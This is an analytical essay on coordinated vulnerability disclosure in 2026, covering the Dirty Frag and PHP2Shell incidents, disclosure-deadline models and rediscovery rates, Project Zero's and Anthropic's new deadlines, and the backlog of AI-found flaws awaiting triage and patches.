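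A recipient can also reveal a flaw by acting on it. Fastly's *PHP2Shell: Why Coordinated Disclosure Matters* points out that if a large network starts filtering out attacks before the announcement, anyone can send it test requests and work out what the filter blocks. A company that protects its own customers early can therefore expose everyone else's. Fastly sells such filters and was criticising a competitor, but the reasoning seems right.

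AI tools may also leak flaws that are still secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) replies to a message from Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer who worried that the operators of public AI services train on what users type. If so, a maintainer who asks such a service to help write a secret fix might help a later user find the flaw. Stanley was also tempted to assume that anyone can easily rediscover a flaw found by an AI tool, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

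### Proving what a finder knew

A finder who keeps quiet about a flaw for months may see somebody else publish it first, and will then struggle to prove they already knew about it. A hash commitment solves most of this problem. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to create two different documents with the same string.

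The finder writes the report d, computes its hash h = H(d), and publishes only h. Once the fix is out, the finder publishes d. Anyone can then check that H(d) equals h, which means the report existed, word for word, when h appeared.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such hashes, with 7,349 entries in early November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each is the hash of a structured document that describes the flaw and gives its location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and the first severity ratings. The document follows a strict format so that everyone who checks the hash uses exactly the same characters. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it has told the maintainer about the flaw. It names the project only when the disclosure period closes, and normally publishes the document then too.

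A hash keeps a document secret only if the document is hard to guess. If someone hashed only the sentence "there is a flaw in OpenSSL", an outsider could identify it by hashing a few thousand likely sentences and looking for a match. A full technical report contains too much detail to guess this way.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time. A finder could also publish thousands of hashes of speculative findings and reveal only the ones that proved correct. Anthropic's rule against removing entries makes this easier to spot because withdrawn entries stay visible, but readers can't tell what the finding was if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing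 it.

### Dirty Frag

The kernel is the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. In April 2026 the researcher Taeyang Lee found Copy Fail, a nine-year-old kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, found two flaws with a similar effect later that month and named them Dirty Frag.

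| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Kim reports one of the two flaws to the kernel's security team |
| 7 May | Kim sends full details to linux-distros, a private mailing list for the organisations that package Linux, under a five-day embargo |
| 7 May, within hours | An unrelated outsider breaks the secrecy, and Kim publishes everything |
| 12 May | The embargo was due to end |

The 30 April date comes from a blog, Code Mastery Centre's *Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026), which also reports that the outsider worked out the flaw independently by reverse engineering. If so, no recipient leaked anything, and the outsider had never agreed to keep quiet. The formula above leaves out the risk of independent discovery, which a shorter list of recipients would not have reduced.

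Kim's timeline, quoted in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, includes an agreement that Kim would publish the exploit if a third party published one first. According to NewMaxx's *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500), Second Linux Kernel LPE in a Week* (2026), Kim published it at the request of the list's maintainers. Users therefore learned about the flaw, and got a working attack on it, before they had a fix. The temporary protection that some had applied against Copy Fail did not stop the attack.

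The people handling the report had reason to expect that someone else would find the flaw. Copy Fail had become public only a week earlier and was in the same part of the kernel, so other researchers were probably searching there. If the distributors had been told on 30 April, they might have had packages ready, but a larger group would have had to keep the secret for longer. The agreement could also have called for releasing the warning and any temporary protection immediately and withholding the exploit until fixes were available. That would have helped little if the outsider's exploit already worked, but the plan didn't allow for checking whether it did.

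### PHP2Shell

PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two PHP flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. In the timeline below, the early history comes from @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), the first attack attempt from Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026), and the final hours from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. Times are in UTC.

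| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer working through the results of an outside audit notices signs of the first flaw, but attempts to fix it stall |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif, a security firm, reports a working attack with the same cause, and OpenAI independently reports the cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, reports a second route to it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further route |
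| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
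| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that packages software, publishes the fix early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes and its advisory |

The forum leak began with a consultant with no connection to PHP. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, and that the contact's own source had said the same. Someone in that chain had passed on the news without its embargo label. The consultant's post gave the severity as 10 out of 10, when PHP had rated it 9.2, but it contained no technical details.

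Some organisations took their websites offline until they could update. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia. Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice. Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) adds Dutch hospitals and Japanese banks.

Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession overreacted. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws are harder to use on a live server than in a demonstration. Legal 500 describes one campaign that took over 25 systems, including some in a US government-affiliated network, and warns that some attacks leave no trace in a server's logs. Many of the closures were probably unnecessary, but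 on 20 October operators had a frightening score, no fix and no way to tell whether their configuration was at risk. PHP could have reassured some of them by naming the most exposed configuration in its first notice, but this would also have told attackers where to look.

The most damaging mistake was a delay in 2024. The developers saw the warning signs but knew of no attack, and each proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or creating other problems. They wanted consensus and couldn't reach it. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The foundation now accepts that the delay was an organisational failure. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the foundation plans to let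 the security team decide by majority and to involve the foundation's leaders sooner.

By late August 2026, three teams using AI tools had independently traced the same cause within two weeks. This strongly suggested that others would soon find it, and the attempted attack on Amazon's decoys suggests that somebody did, or that the details had already leaked. The repair was difficult, and PHP may not have been able to finish it much before October. But PHP could have agreed with its distributors on what would trigger an immediate release.

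Without such a rule, Chainguard decided for itself to release its fix early. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could compare Chainguard's fixed version with the old one to find the flaw, while most users still had nothing to install. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that he had consulted several researchers first and had published the fix for everybody, not just customers. Fastly's records partly support Lorenc, since scanning began almost four hours before Chainguard's release and so can't have been caused by it. But the release did give attackers new information, and PHP then waited another six hours for the scheduled time. Once one fixed version was public, there was a good case for releasing the rest immediately, even if some distributors weren't ready.

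PHP had intended to announce the release in advance, but the leak came first. An earlier public notice, giving the date but no details, would have left the consultant with little to reveal. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that PHP gave such a notice for its next critical fixes, scheduled for 19 November. By then, according to the scanning company Censys, more than half of the servers exposed to PHP2Shell still lacked the October fix.

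## How long a flaw should stay secret

PHP's maintainers released their fix 71 days after Calif reported a working attack. If Calif had set a 30-day disclosure deadline (a publication date fixed in advance), the details would have come out on 10 September, almost six weeks before users had a fix. With a 90-day deadline, the fix would have come first. Yet in November 2026 both Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced plans to shorten their deadlines from 90 days to 30. Whether that is wise depends mostly on how often attackers find the same flaw during the wait, and on how much faster vendors work when a deadline is close.

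### Full disclosure and its critics

Under full disclosure, a finder publishes the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. Bruce Schneier defended the practice in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*. He argued that secrecy makes sense only if attackers won't find the flaw and vendors will spend money fixing flaws the public doesn't know about, and he rejected both assumptions. Customers bear most of the harm from a flaw, so the vendor loses little from a secret one until publication brings bad publicity. By Schneier's account, vendors used to ignore or threaten researchers, and took reports seriously only after researchers began publishing full details. He was happy for finders to give vendors advance notice, but thought this worked only because vendors feared full disclosure.

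A more immediate argument for publishing is that attackers may already be using the flaw, and knowing about it lets users protect themselves. The argument for waiting is that users are safer if the fix comes before the details. Google (2010) described both arguments and noted that there was no particular consensus on which policy protects users better.

In spring 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published attack code for six unfixed flaws in Microsoft products. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* quotes the company as saying that such releases are "never justifiable". SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* reports that CISA soon added three of the six to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. This is good evidence that full disclosure can hurt users, at least when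 it includes attack code, but it doesn't show that users would have been safe without the release. Microsoft credited one of the three, BlueHammer, to two other researchers, so Nightmare Eclipse was probably not the only person who had found it.

A deadline is a compromise between the two positions. It gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and keeps the threat of publication that Schneier thought necessary.

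### What a deadline does to vendors

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled the choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, first sets a protected period T, during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then chooses the day τ on which it releases a fix. In simplified form, the vendor picks the τ that minimises

C(τ) + s × L(τ, T)

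C is the cost of producing the fix, which is lower if the vendor can take its time. L is the customers' loss from attacks. It grows with τ, because attackers have longer to find the flaw, and it grows much faster after T, when everyone knows about it. The fraction s is the share of that loss the vendor bears through lost sales or a damaged reputation.

The best τ for society minimises C + L, with the customers' losses counted in full. Because s is less than 1, the vendor typically takes longer than that. The public body can't order a faster fix, but it can shorten T, which makes a late fix more expensive for the vendor. In the model, shortening T is worthwhile even though some fixes will then arrive after publication. Sometimes the vendor releases its fix on the day the period ends. A longer period does not always lead to a better fix. If some users can protect themselves without a fix, for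 example by switching off the faulty feature, the best T is shorter still.

Calculating a number of days from the model requires knowing how strongly vendors respond. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. But the study measured the effect of publication, and the prospect of publication in two months may well have a weaker effect.

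More direct evidence comes from Project Zero, whose researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws that the team reported under a 90-day deadline in time. They fixed another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and the team published the remaining 60, or about 3%, without a fix. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There was no comparison group, and large vendors might have improved anyway, but a change from "over six months" to 97% within 104 days is hard to attribute to a general trend.

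### Whether finding flaws helps at all

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) questioned whether finding flaws is worthwhile, which both sides of the disclosure debate took for granted. Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw predictably leads to attacks on people who are slow to install the fix, and that it helps only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw privately and used it against everyone. If a program contains a vast number of flaws, and researchers and attackers mostly find different ones, removing a few hundred makes little difference to the attackers.

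Rescorla drew on a public vulnerability database to test whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. If they were, they should have found fewer flaws as each system aged. The data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

More encouragingly, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's oldest code became significantly less frequent over seven and a half years. OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, so the result may not apply to ordinary software, but it does show that the number of flaws left to find can shrink.

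Rescorla's objection is strongest when rediscovery (a second party finding the same flaw independently) is rare. A secret flaw is then also fairly safe, so there is little reason to hurry the vendor. If rediscovery is common, finding flaws is worthwhile and long secrecy is dangerous.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The two best-known measurements, both from 2017, differ a great deal. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked whether and when outsiders had made each underlying flaw public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws within a year.

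In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicates among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the bug records of several large projects, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. In the Android sample, a second party reported 13.9% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90.

RAND's figure is probably too low for this purpose. Public records leave out attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret, and a group that collects exploits has reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Duplicate reports may overstate the danger, because bounty hunters tend to search the same popular products with the same tools. Duplicate reports also leave out some rediscoveries, since few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

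To compare the figures over different periods, assume that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. If the chance over T days is p, the chance over t days is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% in 90 days (Android sample) | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% in 90 days (hypothetical) | 21% | 37% | 50% |

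A steady rate fits the Android data well up to 90 days but is too high after that. It gives 26% by day 120, while the study found a little over 21%, perhaps because vendors had fixed many of the flaws by then.

AI tools have almost certainly raised the rediscovery rate since 2017, but the evidence from 2026 consists of indirect counts and individual cases. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no figure, although Anthropic has sent thousands of reports from which it could presumably calculate one. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports has also risen, so the share of flaws with a second finder may have grown much less.

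The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store. When Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported it, ten other people had already done so in the previous six weeks. On a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a project that hosts security discussions for open-source developers, Clemens Lang described several independent groups using AI to find the same flaw during its embargo. In the same thread, Jacob Bachmeyer shared Jeremy Stanley's doubts about embargoes for flaws found by AI, and argued that people should treat such flaws as already public.

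Asking a model a similar question will not reliably turn up the same flaw. Anthropic's model needed about a thousand runs to find the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. People are also more likely to write about a flaw that two people found independently than about one that nobody else found. Still, RAND's figure for how often this happens now looks far too low for popular software that many people are searching with similar models. It is not absurd to guess that half of the flaws in such software will be found again within 90 days.

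### Weighing a shorter wait

The rediscovery rate can't settle the length of a deadline alone, because publishing an unfixed flaw tells every attacker about it. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a flaw if left to itself. A 30-day deadline either makes it finish in 30 days or has no effect. One way to compare the results is to count the days on which at least one attacker knows about the unfixed flaw. If the flaw stays secret until day 60, the expected number of such days is

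60 − (1 − e^(−60r)) / r

where r is the daily rate of rediscovery. If other people find half of all flaws within 90 days, r is about 0.0077 and the answer is 12 days. A 30-day deadline that works cuts this to 3 days. One that fails raises it to 33, because the flaw is public for a month before the fix. The deadline therefore has to work about 71% of the time to do more good than harm. At the Android sample's rate it has to work 89% of the time, and at RAND's rate over 99%.

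This sum overstates the case for short deadlines by treating a day when one attacker knows about the flaw as being as bad as a day when all attackers do. It also understates the case by ignoring users who can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, and vendors who keep fixing flaws quickly after learning to meet a deadline. Even so, a higher rediscovery rate can't justify a deadline that vendors will mostly miss.

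Vendors would currently miss a 30-day deadline for most flaws. Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page lists the flaws the team reported in 2026, as of 3 November. Of the 84 reports that were at least 30 days old, vendors had closed 18 within 30 days, or about a fifth. They had closed 32 of the 74 that were at least 60 days old within 60 days, and 37 of the 46 that were at least 90 days old within 90. These vendors were working to a 90-day deadline and had no reason to finish in 30, so the figures understate what they could do, but they would still have to speed up a lot to meet a 30-day deadline.

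### From fix to exploit

Even a fix published without details helps attackers, as the dispute over Chainguard's early release showed. Vendors used to count on attackers needing days or weeks to work out the flaw from the fix, which gave users time to update. With the help of a language model, Anand used the published changes from several security fixes to React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to produce a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that experienced engineers used to need days for the same work.

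One expert's success with one set of fixes doesn't prove that every exploit now takes half an hour. Simple flaws also never took long to exploit; attackers were trying to use Heartbleed within a day of its disclosure in 2014. But the people who set disclosure policies accept that exploits can quickly follow fixes. In *Policy and Disclosure*, the announcement of Project Zero's new rules, Silvanovich (2026) calls a gap of zero between fix and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If this model is right, withholding technical details after a fix protects hardly anyone and may lead users to think they have time before they need to update.

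Faster exploits also weaken one of Project Zero's older arguments. The team used to say that publishing an unfixed flaw helped attackers little, because one flaw is usually only part of a full attack, and anyone who could build the rest could find flaws unaided. It also said that very few flaws were still unfixed at the deadline. Both points are less convincing if a language model can build much of the attack and a 30-day deadline leaves many more flaws unfixed.

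### Project Zero's changing deadline

Project Zero has used a 90-day deadline since it began in 2014, but it has changed the rules around it several times. At first it could publish as soon as the vendor had a fix. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial in 2020 in which the team waited the full 90 days even if the fix came early. The team wanted vendors to fix flaws sooner so that users would have more of the 90 days to update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days* reports that Tim Willis, who managed the team, saw no significant change in how long vendors took.

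In 2021 the team therefore switched to a "90 + 30" policy. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* quotes Willis as already hoping to shorten both periods gradually.

In July 2025 Project Zero began giving early notice of flaws. Within about a week of reporting one, it named the vendor and product and gave the report date and the deadline. Willis said the notice was meant for companies that build on other companies' code, as computer makers do with EDK II. A phone maker might take months to include a chip maker's corrected driver, and with early notice it knows to expect a fix. Willis expected the notice to do no harm because it contains no technical details.

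That was probably true in 2025, but it is less clearly so now. The public list shows more than a dozen reports from 25 August 2026 alone about the code Apple uses to read image files. This is a useful hint for anyone who can cheaply point an AI model at the same code. OpenAI was more cautious after the PHP affair. "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability," it wrote in a plan quoted in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

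On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced 90 + 30 with a rule it calls "Full X". It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, with no grace period, whether or not there is a fix. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team will still treat a flaw differently if attackers are already using it, if someone else has published the details, or if the vendor asks for publication.

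| Vendor's fix arrives on | Details public under 90 + 30 | Under Full 90 | Under Full 60 | Under Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 100 | Day 120, with a grace period | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

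For now, the new rule gives vendors who fix a flaw before day 60 a later publication date than before. It is nearly the same as the 2020 trial, which failed to speed vendors up, so any improvement will probably have to come from the cuts to 60 and 30 days.

Silvanovich also argues that a fixed date is more practical because the team and the vendor don't have to agree on whether a flaw counts as fixed. Under the old rule, the team often had to write to a vendor several times to reach that agreement. It can no longer keep up, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

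### Anthropic's dates and OpenAI's discretion

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. It allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, replacing a 90-day deadline for all flaws. The policy leaves more room for negotiation than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress may get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7 more.

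The two organisations disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a fix. Anthropic will normally still wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing them in full, to give users time to update. Project Zero considers that delay pointless. If attackers can work out a flaw from its fix as quickly as Silvanovich thinks, Project Zero is right about skilled attackers. The delay may still hold back people who can run a published exploit but couldn't build one.

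OpenAI sets no disclosure dates. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without it in some circumstances, such as when attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond, or the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence". In October 2026, over a year after adopting this policy, OpenAI was still asking maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be.

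A flexible policy suited PHP, where the fix was difficult and the developers were working on it. With a less willing vendor, such a policy loses much of the benefit of a deadline, because the vendor doesn't know when OpenAI will stop waiting and OpenAI has to justify its decision every time. Project Zero's researchers had already spent a decade letting vendors decide how long to take, with poor results.

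### The objections to 30 days

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures, so the team phased the change in over almost 14 months. Some vendors also warned that companies which saw no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Phasing in the change reduces that risk too, but a vendor still taking 80 days to fix a flaw in 2028 will have little reason to aim for 70.

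Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, worries more about the people who write the fixes. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes him predicting that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

The public list supports that reply, but with only about ten reports. Half of them went to the Linux kernel, many of whose developers are paid to work on it. The others went to small projects such as FreeType, a library for drawing text, which closed all four of its reports within four days. Hutchins is concerned about the volume of reports, and by 2 November maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Anthropic offers to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending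 it a large batch, and includes a suggested fix where it can. These measures seem a better answer to Hutchins than the record of a few well-run projects.

Large companies were slower than the volunteers. Six flaws on Project Zero's list had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of them were in Google's own Android system and Pixel phones. The oldest two dated from 17 March.

Vendors also complained that a strict deadline would make them fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from people who set no deadline. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors already do this. Its solution is for more researchers to set deadlines, so that vendors go back to ranking flaws by their impact. But if every report is due in 30 days and a vendor can't fix them all in time, it will have to choose which deadlines to miss, and missing some of them will expose its users.

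Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the disclosure date, because it changes how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is probably too strong, since attackers have more reason to look for flaws that would give them control of a machine. But severity matters less to the date than it might seem, because a severe flaw does more harm both if an attacker finds it while it is secret and if someone publishes it before a fix. In the sum above, doubling the harm doubles both sides and leaves the break-even point where it was.

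The better argument for Anthropic's approach is that it shows an overworked maintainer what to fix first. But Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. Project Zero avoids disputes over severity by reporting only flaws it considers substantial and giving them all the same deadline.

Project Zero's 30-day deadline sets aside no time for installation. A fix released on day 29 would leave a hospital one day to test it, schedule downtime and install it before the team published the details. Anthropic would normally hold back the full details for 30 days after the fix. It also says it will agree a separate timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Project Zero makes no such promise, although it will still consider rare exceptions for hardware.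 It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

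## Checking reports and repairing systems

A short deadline helps users only if somebody has time to check the report and write the fix. By 2026 people did not have enough time for this, because AI tools could find flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding the report's place in the queue. Reproducing the flaw usually settles whether it is real. Reviewers check whether it is new by comparing it with known flaws and with every other report still waiting, which takes longer as more reports arrive. Seriousness depends on both the code and how people use the software.

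### How a backlog grows

Suppose a project receives a reports a day and can finish c of them. If a is larger than c, the backlog after t days is

B(t) = B(0) + (a − c) × t

Sorting the reports better doesn't change this sum, though it does let the team fix the serious flaws first.

Waits also get long before a team reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, reports arrive at random and one person handles them in order, taking a random amount of time on each. The average time from a report's arrival to its completion is then 1 / (c − a) weeks, where c is the average number of reports the person can finish in a week and a is the average number that arrive. For a maintainer who can finish 10 reports a week, that is a fifth of a week if 5 arrive, a whole week if 9 arrive, and two weeks if 9.5 arrive. Real waits are often longer because reports come in batches.

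### Anthropic's open-source figures

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The company publishes running totals for the open-source work, which show where reports pile up.

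The November figures below come from Anthropic. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), except for the split between reviewed and unreviewed reports, which comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. A candidate is anything a model flagged as a possible flaw.

| Running total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
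|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about 3 fixes a day. The share of reports they had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers would need about 3.8 years to clear that backlog at the same pace.

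The pace of fixes has hardly changed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cited a total of 421 patched flaws from Anthropic's late-August update. That works out at 3.4 fixes a day before the update and 3.1 a day after it, while the number of reports waiting kept rising. We would expect this if the pace is limited by maintainers' time.

A second backlog grew inside Anthropic because its models produced 91 candidates a day while the outside firms reviewed 27. The number of candidates no firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates, assuming no new ones arrived.

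In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average can include only those patched flaws, so it leaves out the slower cases and makes patching look faster than the totals suggest.

The May and November totals don't cover exactly the same things. Anthropic described the May totals as the findings of Mythos Preview alone, while the November totals also include findings from its other Claude models. In November, Anthropic also stopped counting many reports after discovering that they duplicated its other findings. In October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November total is 3,225. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference, which is close to the 1,654 listed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers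 still had to open those reports, and may actually have received about 30 a day. The number of fixes is probably too low as well, because some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the change itself.

### What "confirmed" includes

Outside firms reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. These firms count a flaw as confirmed if it is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might not fix a flaw because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code, or because the project's developers never promised that the software would withstand that kind of attack.

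The 94.2% also applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Anthropic gives the firms the apparently serious candidates first, so the percentage could be higher or lower among the rest.

The table also doesn't follow a single group of flaws through successive checks. Anthropic sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws through the firms. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Several maintainers have asked it to slow down. Delaying reports for their sake is reasonable for minor flaws but harder to defend for serious ones, since nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about, and somebody else may find it first. In the September article,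 Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The share of reviewed candidates confirmed as valid rose from 91.4% in late August to 94.2% by November, but better findings can't explain all of that rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the late-August totals as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. Firms can't confirm more candidates than they review, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier results or changed what it counts.

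Severity ratings matter most when a team can't fix everything, but Claude's ratings are a poor guide to what maintainers think. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated. But Garrity found that, among those maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The firms see much the same technical evidence as Claude, while maintainers know how people use their software. When nine in ten findings are rated high or critical, those ratings no longer help a team choose which to fix first.

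### Why one critic counts 217 fixes

The best-known criticism of these figures comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed on 2 November, 15 more than in September. It calculates that the 217 are 0.57% of all 37,966 candidates.

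This comparison is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers. VulnCheck calls the candidates "reported findings", but Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them, and maintainers can't fix the rest. The fairer figure is 629 out of 5,087, or 12.4%. Some press accounts added other errors. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wrongly puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the candidates. It also says that 4,866 of the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals had gone to maintainers, but gives this share as almost 13%. The correct share is 92%; 4,866 is roughly 13% of all candidates.

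Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figure of 217 with Anthropic's 629 and noted that VulnCheck has products to sell, though Anthropic does too. The 629 are reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's glossary doesn't define "fixed", but a finding apparently gets that label in the ledger only when Anthropic publishes its details, which can be long after the repair.

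Anthropic's 45-day wait after a fix can't explain the whole gap. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by late August, so the wait had ended for all of them well before November. Anthropic has probably fallen behind in publishing. On 16 November it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without being made public, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

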